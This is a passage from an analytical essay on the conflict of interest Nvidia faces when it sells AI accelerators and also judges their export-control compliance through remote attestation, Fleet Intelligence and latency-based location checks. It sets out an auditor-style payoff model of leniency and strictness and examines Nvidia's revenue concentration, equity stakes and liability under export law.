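# Conflict of interest when a chipmaker sells AI accelerators and judges their compliance

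## Which parts of a remote check does the chipmaker control?

AI accelerators are the chips used to train and run AI models, and most of those in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs). The United States restricts where the most capable ones may go, and its government wants a way to check remotely whether a chip sold abroad is still in a permitted country and with a permitted user. Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators, can do part of this check. It designs the chips, installs the secret keys they use to identify themselves, signs their firmware (the low-level software on the chip), publishes the measurements that correct firmware should produce, and runs a service that compares a chip's report with those measurements. It also earns its revenue from selling to the companies whose chips it checks.

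That is a conflict of interest in the ordinary professional sense. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about medicine in the 1990s, described a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to distort judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's health. The philosopher Michael Davis emphasised the relationship between two parties, in which one depends on the other's judgement and the one who judges has an interest that makes that judgement less reliable than normal. On both accounts the conflict lies in the situation, so a judge who hears her brother's case has a conflict even if she rules fairly.

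The chipmaker's primary duty is to give an accurate verdict to whoever acts on it, which in export control usually means the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that enforces the rules. Its secondary interest is revenue from the operator, the company that owns or runs the chips. Wanting revenue is legitimate, and the conflict would remain even if Nvidia were found to have judged every customer correctly. How much the conflict matters depends largely on how much judgement the checker exercises. A party that runs fixed arithmetic on fixed inputs has little room to distort the result, so this section examines which parts of a check leave more room.

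### Who does what in remote attestation

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a device sends signed statements about its identity and state to a distant party. The usual vocabulary for it comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most internet standards. The document is informational, so it defines terms and describes who sends what to whom but sets no binding requirements. It defines six roles that matter here.

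- The attester is the device. It produces evidence, meaning signed statements about itself.
- The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device measures and signs properly. An endorsement can be a certificate for the key inside the chip.
- The reference value provider, again typically the manufacturer, publishes the values that good evidence should match.
- The verifier carries out the appraisal: it compares the evidence with the endorsements and reference values and produces a result.
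- The verifier owner writes the rules that the verifier applies.
- The relying party acts on the result, for instance by letting a device onto a network or, in export control, by opening an investigation.

Birkholz and colleagues put no limit on how many of these roles one organisation may hold. They call the combination of roles and entities "arbitrary" and give the pairing of endorser with reference value provider as an example. They are interested in how this affects message formats. For example, an organisation that writes both the rules and the reference values can send them as a single bundle.

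This is sensible for people designing a protocol, who worry about forged devices, stolen keys and malware, not a verifier's commercial motives. But it means that conforming to the architecture is no evidence of independence. Nor is adopting the extra protection they suggest for a cautious relying party, which is to make the verifier attest to its own state before anyone accepts its results. Nvidia does something similar. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to its attestation service, the service runs in an attested enclave, a protected area of a cloud machine. That helps against an intruder who wants to tamper with Nvidia's verifier, but not against a lenient rule that Nvidia wrote on purpose, because the enclave would run that rule as written.

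A verifier has to start from a key it already accepts, and everything else in the check depends on that key. In the typical setup the key is the manufacturer's, and this dependence on the manufacturer is hard to remove however the roles are arranged.

### One check, from nonce to verdict

Nvidia's *Attestation Suite Architecture Overview* lists four parts of a remote check. Nvidia wrote one, the software kit that collects evidence on the customer's machine, and runs the other three as cloud services. These are the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which verifies the evidence; a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service, which supplies the reference values; and a certificate revocation service.

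A check opens with a nonce, an unpredictable number that the checking party supplies and the chip must include in its signed reply. A matching nonce shows that the chip signed the reply after the number existed, so an operator cannot replay an old clean report. Who controls the nonce depends on who runs the check. A customer testing its own machines can generate the nonce itself. In Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring product described below, the software on the customer's server stores an address on the service's backend for nonces. A matching nonce shows only that the signature is recent. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, the device may have recorded the measurements much earlier, for example when it booted.

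Nvidia's driver then passes the request to the GPU, which returns a report signed with a key on the chip. The report contains the nonce and measurements of the GPU's firmware and driver state. The operator controls the server around the chip and can refuse to request a report, but if the hardware resists tampering, the operator cannot edit one without invalidating the signature. Nvidia designed the measurement circuitry, the driver that relays the request and the process that installed the key.

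To confirm whose key made the signature, the verifier next follows a chain of certificates upward from the chip's key. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists everything that goes into a verdict, requires the chain to be valid, belong to Nvidia's own certificate hierarchy, be neither expired nor revoked, and match the firmware identity in the report. Nvidia is the only endorser in this process.

The verifier checks each certificate with Nvidia's revocation service, which returns a status of good, revoked or unknown. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for two Blackwell GPUs (the generation after Hopper), the chips' own certificates expire on 31 December 9999. Such a certificate will never lapse in practice, so revocation is the only way to withdraw an endorsement from a chip already in the field. Revocation requires somebody at Nvidia to decide that a given chip or batch no longer deserves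 its certificate, and the customer who paid for that chip will notice. A certificate can also be put in a halfway state, revoked with the reason "hold", which adds a warning message to the result.

The verifier gets its reference values from two signed manifests, one for the driver and one for the vBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. Nvidia generates the vBIOS manifests as part of building the firmware. Anyone can download them, and a page on an IETF wiki examines one, for a network card rather than a GPU, as it stood in April 2025. That manifest names Nvidia as its signer. Nvidia issued the fifteen-year signing certificate to itself, and the address for checking whether it has been revoked is also Nvidia's. The manifest contains five measurements. Four are hashes, which are short fingerprints of a piece of data, and the other is a raw value that Nvidia had not documented for that product.

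An outsider can check that a device's firmware hash exactly matches the value Nvidia publishes. But the hash alone doesn't show what the firmware does, whether it is sound, or why Nvidia approved it. Nvidia is judging its own firmware, and this conflict, called self-review, would exist even if Nvidia made no money from its chips.

The comparison comes last and is the most mechanical step, since each measurement either matches or doesn't. The verifier also records whether secure boot is on, whether debugging facilities are off and whether the driver and vBIOS versions agree with their manifests, which comes to about thirty items per GPU in the current format. Reducing those items to a single overall true or false takes some judgement. When NRAS does this, Nvidia is both the verifier and the verifier owner. NRAS then signs the result as a token, so that anyone who receives it can confirm that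 it came from Nvidia unaltered.

A relying party can set its own stricter rules for the thirty items, such as requiring a recent firmware version, because the token includes them all. But Intel tells its customers that the single overall field is the primary one to check for a pass or fail, and most will presumably follow that advice.

### When someone else runs the comparison

Nvidia can do the comparison through its remote service, or customers can do the same comparison on their own machines with a local verifier that Nvidia supplies. Nvidia clearly prefers the remote service in its documentation, where the page on that service is titled *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*.

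That label may be partly self-serving, but there is a real reason for it. If the operator is under suspicion, a verdict computed on the operator's own server is weak evidence, because the operator can alter the software that prints "pass". A token signed by an outside party is much harder to fake. Anyone who accepts the label is assuming that the operator is the one to worry about and that Nvidia is not.

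The more interesting arrangement for a regulator is a third party that runs the comparison, and Intel offers the best documented example. Intel Trust Authority is a cloud service that checks whether a machine is in a known good state before its owner entrusts it with sensitive data. It grew up around Intel's own processors, and it now covers machines that pair an Intel processor with Nvidia GPUs. Intel describes the setup as having two independent verifiers. In the standard configuration it works like this:

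1. Intel's software on the customer's machine collects separate evidence from the processor and from the GPUs.
2. Intel's service appraises the processor evidence itself.
3. It forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS.
4. NRAS appraises that evidence and returns a token with Nvidia's signature.
5. Intel checks the certificate on the token and places the token inside its own.

So Intel confirms that the GPU verdict came from Nvidia but does not assess the GPU itself. A reader could easily mistake Intel's signature on the outer token for a second opinion. If NRAS is down or too slow, Intel's service returns an error and no token. Customers who do not supply an Nvidia access key get no guarantee of availability, and Nvidia may throttle their requests. "Independent" is accurate in the sense that two companies each run a verifier, but Intel appraises its own processors and Nvidia appraises its own GPUs.

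Intel has since added an option to verify GPU evidence with a locally deployed component instead of calling NRAS. This is a step towards an independent check, but the local component still depends on Nvidia for every reference manifest and every certificate status. Nvidia therefore still decides which chips count as genuine, whether they keep that status, and which firmware counts as correct. It can make a chip fail in Intel's verifier by revoking a certificate, or make altered firmware pass there by publishing a new reference value.

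Nvidia loses the ability to make quiet exceptions when Intel, rather than NRAS, runs the comparison. An exception for a favoured customer could sit inside NRAS, where no outsider would see it. If Intel runs the comparison, that exception has to appear in a manifest or a certificate status that Nvidia gives to someone else. Nvidia could in principle give different answers to different callers, but the answers are signed, so two callers who compared them would have proof. Moving the comparison therefore leaves Nvidia's power over the outcome largely intact but makes its use easier to detect, which is a considerable benefit when there is a conflict of interest.

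Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the remaining dependence on the manufacturer. A verifier can store the keys of individual devices instead of the manufacturer's key, or an owner can run its own endorser that vouches only for devices it owns. Either way, the verifier accepts only those particular chips, rather than any chip the manufacturer certifies. Someone still has to establish at the start that each key belongs to a real chip, by asking the manufacturer or by analysing the device. The reference values still have to come from the firmware's author, because only the author knows firsthand what it built.

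### How Fleet Intelligence works

Intel's service is for confidential computing, where customers want proof that a machine will protect their data. Compliance checking has to run every day across whole data centres, on machines whose owners may not want such proof. Nvidia's product for this is Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as an opt-in maintenance dashboard for temperature, power draw and failing parts. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that specialist cloud providers outside the United States must use it.

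The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent is open source, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Nvidia, 2026), and only reads from the server. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the operator enrols by obtaining a token from Nvidia's site, which the agent exchanges for working credentials. The agent then streams data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists dozens of fields in this data, including each GPU's serial number and the server's public internet address.

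For the integrity check, the agent collects evidence from the GPU and sends it to NRAS. According to Nvidia's general-availability announcement in May 2026, NRAS returns a pass or fail to the Fleet Intelligence service, daily or on demand. The operator sees the result on a dashboard and can download it as a report. If the operator gives that report to BIS, the regulator sees a summary produced by three Nvidia services. One supplies the reference values, NRAS uses them to reach a verdict, and Fleet Intelligence compiles the report.

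Nvidia presents its open-source agent as auditable, and an operator can read the code to confirm what data leaves the building. But the published code covers only the operator's side of the connection, and a regulator would also want to know what happens in the Nvidia service that stores the history and displays the results. Open code also lets an operator build a modified agent that reports false data, though a determined operator could tamper with closed software too. The chip's signature matters so much because signed data is hard to fake. Ordinary telemetry, such as temperature or utilisation, lacks this protection, so Nvidia has to trust the software on the operator's server.

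Fleet Intelligence gets that signature only from Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin. On Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, the agent runs without attestation. Hopper chips support attestation in general, and Intel lists the H100 among the GPUs its service can check through NRAS. But Intel's service handles GPUs in confidential-computing mode. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide says that attestation in Fleet Intelligence is for machines outside that mode and requires Blackwell or newer. In December 2025 an Nvidia official told Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, that the company was looking at options for the earlier generations.

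The gap covers chips that smugglers have wanted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS that traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs along regional trade routes into China. The models were the A100, the H100 and the AD102 series, all older than Blackwell. The transactions dated from 2022 to 2025, so the sample was bound to lean towards older hardware, and newer chips will make up a growing share of what is worth smuggling. For now, the dashboard's inventory of a Hopper fleet comes from the operator's own servers.

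#### Estimating where a chip is

Nvidia says that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. The location feature fits that statement because it works by timing. The software measures the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs, which gives a rough idea of distance. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply comes back within ten milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. In practice it is much nearer, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to respond.

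A quick reply rules out distant places, but a slow one rules out very little because the cause might be distance, a congested network or a busy machine. An operator can add delay but cannot remove it, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one next to a server in Frankfurt, provided that the reply comes from the chip and not from an accomplice's computer near the server. Reuters reported that the feature would use the chip's confidential-computing capabilities, presumably to prevent that trick. The Nvidia official said the feature's accuracy was on a par with that of other internet services, which may well be enough to tell distant countries apart but is much less useful near a border.

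Nvidia decides where to put its servers and, if it uses the estimate to judge compliance, how much delay is too much. TecnoAndroid notes that the November announcement did not specify how location checks would work during audits. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

A second piece of location information comes from the operator. Each machine can carry a label called a compute zone, which groups servers that share a physical or cloud location. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the agent has supplied this label since version 1.4.2, and nobody can assign it in the service any more. Because the operator types it in at enrolment, the label is useful for organising a dashboard but has no value as evidence against the operator.

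The operator can also withdraw from the check with a single command, which removes the credentials and stops the flow of data. Nvidia lists decommissioning a machine and troubleshooting a login among the normal reasons to use this command. A chip that stops reporting may have been scrapped, cut off by a broken router or shipped elsewhere, and someone has to decide which explanation to pursue.

### What a pass establishes

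A successful attestation is good evidence that a particular chip holds a key that Nvidia certified, that its recorded firmware measurements match values that Nvidia published, and that it signed this report after the nonce was generated. This assumes that nobody has extracted the key from the chip or copied it at the factory. Under that assumption, the conclusions rest on cryptographic checks that anyone with the evidence and Nvidia's published material can repeat.

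An integrity check does not show whether a chip is where it should be. A smuggled accelerator with untouched firmware is a genuine Nvidia product in good condition, so it should pass. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about office laptops. A company may want only the laptops it owns on its network, rather than every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer, and the manufacturer's endorsement does not show which laptops those are. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list the integrity verdict and the location as separate fields, which version 1.9 renamed to `verificationCheck` and `location`.

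Export controls depend mostly on a chip's location, owner and use, each of which requires further inference. Location is inferred from the timing estimate, the internet address and the operator's own label. The signed result includes a device identifier but no field for an owner, so someone must match the identifier against sales and shipping records held by the chipmaker and its resellers. Telemetry shows how busy the chip is but not what it computes or for whom, so a company barred from buying a chip can rent one without the chip moving or failing a check.

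The questions regulators care about most depend on interpreting delays, missing responses and sales records. Nvidia holds much of that material and would do much of the interpreting. It has the least discretion when comparing measurements, but that comparison settles a question of only minor interest to regulators.

Each cell in the table pairs a role with a party. "Conflict" means that the party in that role exercises judgement on a matter in which it has a stake.

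| Role | Nvidia | Operator | Intel Trust Authority | Regulator, such as BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Designs the chip and installs its key | Owns the chip and runs the server around it | None for GPUs | None |
| Endorser | Issues and revokes chip certificates. Conflict: revocation harms a paying customer | None in Nvidia's system | None for GPUs | None |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the correct measurements. Conflict: reviews its own firmware | None | None for GPUs | None |
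| Verifier | Runs NRAS and Fleet Intelligence. Conflict: judges its own customers and its own product | Can run the local verifier. Conflict: judges itself | Forwards GPU evidence to NRAS, or compares it locally with Nvidia's values | None at present |
| Verifier owner | Sets the rules for a pass in NRAS. Conflict: the rules decide which customers fail | Sets the rules for a local check. Conflict: writes its own test | Sets the rules for its own service, within what Nvidia supplies | Writes export rules, not the rules inside NRAS |
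| Relying party | Can act on results when it decides on partner status or further sales. Conflict: a penalty costs it revenue | Uses results for maintenance | Passes results on to its customers | Acts on the verdict |

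## What does the chipmaker gain or lose by its verdict?

A chipmaker that judges a customer's compliance often also decides whether to keep selling to that customer. Auditors have the same problem, since the companies they audit choose and pay them, and economists who study auditing have worked out when an auditor is likely to favor a client. Most of their argument also applies to chipmakers, but one important part does not.

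### The auditor's bond

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability that the auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounts and reports it. The auditor needs competence to discover a breach and independence to report it. A new auditor would have to learn the client's books, and changing auditors costs the client money too, so the incumbent can charge somewhat more than the work costs it. The future profit it expects from keeping the client is called a quasi-rent. The client can threaten to take that profit away by leaving, which tempts the auditor to keep quiet about a breach.

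But an auditor usually has other clients, and it earns a quasi-rent on each of them. Companies buy audits because investors believe them. If the auditor is caught hiding one client's breach, its signature is worth less to all the others, and they will leave or pay less. DeAngelo treated the profit from the other clients as a kind of bond, which the auditor forfeits if it is caught. Large audit firms have larger bonds, so she expected them to be more independent. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, built a broader theory on the same idea, centered on diversified fee income, because an auditor can risk offending a client that provides 1% of its income, but perhaps not one that provides 30%.

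For a chipmaker, the quasi-rent is the profit on future chip sales, and it creates the temptation DeAngelo described. The bond is weaker, because Nvidia's other customers buy computing power and few of them need outsiders to believe Nvidia's compliance verdicts. A cloud company that learns Nvidia judged a smuggler compliant has little reason to stop buying GPUs, and might even be relieved.

Some customers do care. A bank that uses attestation to protect its data might wonder what else Nvidia had approved too easily. But it is mostly BIS, Congress, the courts and perhaps investors who can punish Nvidia for leniency. They have to act deliberately, whereas an auditor's clients punish it simply by protecting their own interests. A government may also hesitate to do serious damage to the main supplier of its own AI industry.

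### A payoff model

A simple inequality puts these considerations together. Leniency pays the chipmaker when

p·s·V + L > q·F

where

- V is the future profit the chipmaker expects from the customer;
- p is the chance that an adverse finding ends sales to that customer;
- s is the share of the lost sales that the chipmaker cannot resell to somebody else;
- L is the legal liability that the finding itself creates for the chipmaker;
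- q is the chance that outsiders discover the leniency;
- F is the penalty and lost reputation if they do.

The left side is what the chipmaker saves by being lenient, and the right side is the expected cost of getting caught.

Suppose a cloud company plans to buy $6bn of accelerators over the next few years. At a gross margin of 75%, V is $4.5bn. (Gross margin leaves out research and office costs, but those hardly change when the chipmaker loses one customer.) Let p be 0.9, L zero and F $5bn. These numbers are only illustrative.

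In a shortage, s might be 0.1. The left side is then 0.9 × 0.1 × $4.5bn, or about $0.4bn. Dividing by F gives a break-even q of about 8%, so leniency pays only if the chance of exposure is lower than that. In a glut, s might be 0.8. The left side rises to $3.24bn and the break-even to about 65%, so leniency can pay even when exposure is more likely than not.

A chipmaker loses less by failing a customer on compliance when chips are scarce, because other buyers are waiting. It can sell that customer's accelerators to the next company in line at much the same price, so it loses only the revenue from chips it cannot sell elsewhere, plus some delay and paperwork. In a glut, no other buyer is waiting and the chips go unsold.

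Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, described this flexibility when she told investors that the company's platform is "fungible and durable" and can serve other business if a partner changes its plans (Fortune, 2026). She was defending Nvidia's investments in AI companies, but the same flexibility means Nvidia loses little money by cutting off a smuggler.

The market in late 2026 looks closer to the shortage case. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), revenue in the quarter to 25 October was 103% higher than a year earlier. But Nvidia had committed to $390bn of future supply and capacity, up from $119bn two quarters before, with $203bn of it due in the next fiscal year. If demand fell, s would rise, and so would V. If Nvidia has to pay for the parts whether or not it sells the chips, a lost $6bn order can cost it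 up to $6bn, not just the $4.5bn margin. With V at $6bn, the break-even in a glut is about 86%. Some of the supply agreements allow Nvidia to cancel or reschedule, which would reduce the loss.

In the model, leniency is a single decision, but a customer who moved chips illegally in March is still in breach in June, and each time the chipmaker passes that customer again, it risks being found out. If outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering the leniency each quarter, the cumulative chance is nearly 10% after two quarters, which exceeds the shortage threshold, and about 46% after three years. This favours honesty if decision-makers at the chipmaker think three years ahead.

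The person making the decision may not share the company's incentives. A sales manager loses a bonus this year if a large account fails, while F falls on the whole company, possibly after the manager has left. DeAngelo's argument treats the firm as one decision-maker, but people within a firm can have reasons to be dishonest even when its overall incentives favour honesty. In November 2026 Nvidia created three senior compliance and security posts that report directly to the chief executive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. That should take some decisions away from sales staff, although the chief executive is also responsible for sales.

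### How concentrated is Nvidia's revenue?

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the October quarter, Tom's Hardware reported, so the 75% in the example is realistic. Few makers of physical goods earn that much on each sale, and with a margin that high, losing a customer costs the company a lot of profit.

It also depends on a few very large buyers. Three direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of revenue in that quarter, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026), and the largest share was about $16bn. Unpaid bills are even more concentrated. In its report for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) disclosed that five direct customers owed 70% of its receivables, or about $44bn. Payment is normally due shortly after delivery, but some buyers with strong credit have between 90 days and a year to pay. Being owed so much by so few buyers gives the company another reason not to upset a large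 customer.

A direct customer in the filings is whoever buys from Nvidia, which may be a company that builds servers for many operators. If Nvidia found one of those operators non-compliant, it would not necessarily lose the server builder's business. The figures are therefore an upper limit on how much Nvidia depends on any one operator through a server builder, and the actual dependence could be much lower.

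Very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, bought $60.1bn of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October quarter. AI cloud providers, industrial firms and other enterprises together bought $47.5bn, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. This second group includes the specialist AI clouds, or neoclouds, and the non-US neoclouds are the ones that must run Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia does not publish its sales to non-US neoclouds separately, so outsiders cannot give a firm figure for their V as a class.

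### Nvidia as shareholder and guarantor

Nvidia also owns parts of its customers. Mint's *How Nvidia’s investment juggernaut can jump from big to enormous* counted $99bn of equity investments as of 26 July 2026, including stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius, along with a right to buy up to $2.1bn of shares in a third neocloud, IREN. The portfolio has grown since. According to Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones en empresas* (2026), the stakes in private companies alone rose from $22bn in January to $65.5bn in November through new purchases and rising valuations.

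Nebius is headquartered in Amsterdam and IREN in Sydney. If companies count as non-US based on where they are headquartered, Nvidia will be using its own tool to check companies whose share prices affect its accounts.

Nvidia also supports neoclouds through AI cloud agreements, under which a cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia promises to rent capacity from it. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers rent the capacity, and Nvidia receives a share of the revenue if business goes well enough. If Nvidia reported a serious breach at such a company and its customers left, Nvidia would lose any revenue share and might have to pay rent on the empty capacity unless the contract released it. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’* put these commitments at $32bn in the October quarter, down from $36bn in July.

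The largest single commitment supports OpenAI. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105bn of lease and power payments on data centres in Ohio, and in exchange the site will use Nvidia's hardware almost exclusively. The guarantee takes effect building by building, starting in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has made no payments on any of its guarantees so far. Smuggling is unlikely at an American company's site in Ohio, but if a future rule checked what chips are used for, and not just where they are, Nvidia would have a very large financial interest in whether the site complied.

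Financing its customers removes much of the protection that a shortage gives Nvidia. In a shortage, Nvidia can sell a failed customer's chips to somebody else, but it cannot sell its shares in that customer at the old price. This loss therefore goes on the left side of the inequality without being multiplied by s. If an adverse finding would cost Nvidia an expected $1bn on shares and guarantees, the break-even in the shortage example rises from 8% to about 28%.

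Critics also accuse Nvidia of inflating demand by funding its own buyers. According to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s A.I. Bets Beyond GPUs* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang replied that Nvidia's money is only a small fraction of the capital that leading AI developers need. Kress has said that the company's risk on the investments is limited. Both replies may be right about demand and financial risk, but neither addresses how investing in a company could affect Nvidia's judgment of its compliance. A stake that is small for the customer can still be large enough to influence the person deciding a borderline case.

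### What exposure would cost

The $5bn assumed for F needs the most justification. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum civil penalty for each violation at the greater of a fixed sum and twice the transaction's value. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum to about $375,000 by 2025. A criminal conviction carries a fine of up to $1m per violation and, for individuals, up to twenty years in prison. If all $6bn of sales in the example counted as violations, the civil maximum would be $12bn.

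In practice BIS has settled for much less. In 2023 the American company Seagate agreed to pay $300m for selling about $1.1bn of hard drives to Huawei without licences. BIS called it the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history, but it was about a quarter of the value of the sales, and the statutory maximum was $2.2bn. The largest BIS penalty up to the end of 2025 was against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which agreed in 2018 to pay $1bn and put another $400m in escrow.

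If F were $300m, the size of Seagate's penalty, leniency would pay in the shortage example even if exposure were certain, because the sales it saved would be worth $0.4bn. If F were $1.4bn, the size of ZTE's, leniency would pay as long as q, the chance of exposure, stayed below about 29%. Fines of the size that BIS has imposed would not keep a company with Nvidia's margins honest. Most of a $5bn F has to come from losses other than fines.

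Before ZTE's settlement, BIS had barred American companies from supplying it, and within weeks ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. A ban on exports by Nvidia would cost far more than $5bn, but the threat is not very believable, because a ban would also cut off the foreign customers whom the US government wants to keep on American technology. Milder penalties, such as slower licences or tighter rules for a region, are easier to imagine. Tom's Hardware reports that new BIS measures in November 2026 led Nvidia to stop shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. If lax checking leads to rules like these, the chipmaker loses sales, and customers who did nothing wrong lose access to its chips.

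Investors are another source of pressure. Huang resigned as chief executive in November and returned later that month, when both houses of Congress were investigating alleged chip smuggling. The credit-rating agency S&P warned that it might downgrade Nvidia, citing diversion allegations among its reasons. S&P expected to lower the rating by only one notch, but Tom's Hardware reported its warning that it could go further if investigations suggested harm to Nvidia's reputation or prospects.

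At the $4.5 trillion valuation that Observer gave in February 2026, a lasting 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $45bn. Using $45bn as F lowers the break-even to about 1% in a shortage and 7% in a glut. Someone who accepts DeAngelo's argument can therefore fairly say that Nvidia has an exceptionally large amount to lose, but it is hard to know whether it would actually lose it. Amid the November turmoil, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130bn for the following quarter, which suggests that suspicion alone was not driving many customers away.

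### When a finding becomes evidence against the seller

The worked example set L at zero, but US export law gives a seller reason to worry about what it finds out.

If Nvidia sells chips to an authorised buyer in Malaysia who later ships them to China, Nvidia has not broken the rules merely because its chips ended up there. Regulators can impose civil penalties for some export violations, such as shipping without a required licence, without proving that the company knew about the violation. But when somebody else diverts the chips, the seller's liability depends largely on what it knew. The Export Administration Regulations forbid a company to sell, finance or service an item when it knows that a violation connected with the item has occurred or is about to occur.

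An adverse finding gives the chipmaker that knowledge. Repairing the diverted chips could then itself be a violation, and further sales to the same buyer become very hard to defend. The finding also raises questions about earlier sales. Suppose Nvidia concludes in June that a customer has moved its chips, and the records show that their estimated location shifted in February. Between those months, Nvidia sold the customer another $500m of chips. The later discovery does not by itself make those sales unlawful, because their legality depends on what Nvidia knew at the time. But an investigator would ask who saw the February data, and the maximum penalty on those sales is $1bn. If Nvidia's lawyers thought there was an even chance of paying that much, L would be $0.5bn and the break-even in the shortage example would rise from 8% to about 18%.

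This gives a seller an incentive to learn less. The regulations address this by defining knowledge to include "awareness of a high probability" that something is happening or will happen, and they allow this awareness to be inferred from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. In its guidance, BIS tells exporters "Do not self-blind" and warns them not to cut off information that reaches them in the normal course of business. A company that sees warning signs and declines to investigate can therefore be treated as having known.

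In the model, L is the chipmaker's liability with a finding minus its liability without one. The rule on wilful blindness raises the liability without a finding, which lowers L. If BIS is certain to obtain the February data anyway, a finding adds almost nothing to Nvidia's exposure, and L is close to zero. L can be negative, because BIS reduces penalties for companies that voluntarily report violations and treats deliberately not disclosing a significant violation as an aggravating factor. Ignoring the data would also raise F, since the chipmaker would be caught as a knowing participant rather than a careless one.

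The rule's weakness is that it mainly covers facts a company already has or warning signs it has already seen, and does not generally require a seller to build a new monitoring system to look for more. Before Fleet Intelligence existed, Nvidia could truthfully say that it did not know where most of its chips were. It largely loses that defence for customers who send it data every day. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a tool that collects little or produces vague results, because vague results would not give Nvidia knowledge of anything.

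Nvidia has chosen to require non-US neoclouds to use the tool, which is some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. But both houses of Congress were investigating Nvidia at the time, and that probably made ignorance look more dangerous than it had a year earlier.

### Reasons to be too strict

The incentives described so far encourage a chipmaker to be lenient. But it can also profit by failing a device or customer that an impartial checker would pass, and this is plausible in four situations.

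Nvidia's clearest incentive to fail a customer is in the second-hand market. A company that buys used accelerators pays Nvidia nothing, so V is close to zero for that company and a failed check costs Nvidia no sales. If the failure makes the chips unusable for regulated work, the owner may have to buy new ones. If replacing a fleet would cost $200m, including $150m of gross profit for Nvidia, and one owner in three would do it, each failed fleet would earn Nvidia about $50m on average.

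A chipmaker could also gain from leaving older chips unverified. If it stops supporting a generation, or never extends its checking service to it, the owners can't prove that their chips comply. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for example, does not currently attest Hopper chips. If a rule treated every chip without attestation as non-compliant, owners of legal Hopper chips would have to upgrade, and Nvidia would sell them the replacements.

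A chip running another supplier's firmware fails the compliance check because the firmware matches no approved value. A chipmaker that wants customers to depend on its own software has no commercial reason to approve an alternative, however safe. A chipmaker could also judge customers more harshly if they buy from its rivals, or let them expect that it would.

Severity is hard to prove because each of these decisions has a reasonable explanation. Smugglers do use resale. Old hardware often lacks the circuitry for a reliable check, and altered firmware can misreport everything else on the chip. A regulator that wants fewer diverted chips is unlikely to complain about too many failures. The customer might complain, but it would have to show that a technical verdict had a commercial motive, while depending on the chipmaker for its next delivery.

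Nvidia has used software terms to separate its markets before. At the end of 2017 it changed the driver licence for its GeForce gaming cards to prohibit most use in data centres, where it sells more expensive products. The company said the gaming cards were not designed for continuous data-centre work. That was probably true, but the restriction also protected sales of the more expensive cards.

### Complaints about punishing disloyal customers

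Competitors have accused Nvidia of something closer to retaliation. In February 2024 Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chipmaker Groq, told the Wall Street Journal that customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were meeting its competitors. Huang told investors the same month that Nvidia tries to allocate its chips fairly. Ross had an obvious interest in making the claim, and he was reporting other people's fears rather than a delay he had seen. Nvidia has since taken a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology.

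Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the US Justice Department had sent Nvidia a subpoena, and that officials worried the company was making it harder to switch suppliers and penalising buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia said it had asked the department and had not been subpoenaed. It also said it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. The department had filed no public case by the end of 2025.

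France's competition authority searched Nvidia's offices in 2023. Reuters reported in 2024 that the authority was preparing charges, but it had published none by the end of 2025. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law in connection with its purchase of the networking company Mellanox, and said it would continue investigating. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects. The finding came during trade talks with Washington, so outsiders should interpret it cautiously.

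These complaints are about delivery dates, not attestation verdicts, but they describe a supplier using its discretion over something customers badly need to discourage them from buying from competitors. If the accusation is correct, control over compliance verdicts would give Nvidia another way to do this. Even if it is false, customers who believe that buying elsewhere will bring them trouble may stay with Nvidia without it doing anything.

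Nvidia also has less reason to extort loyalty because it can buy it openly and lawfully, and extortion could bring an antitrust case. It got near-exclusive use of the Ohio site by offering a guarantee. Daniel Newman, an analyst quoted by Asianet Newsable, similarly sees its support for neoclouds as a bet on large cloud companies that will not design competing chips.

### Large customers and small ones

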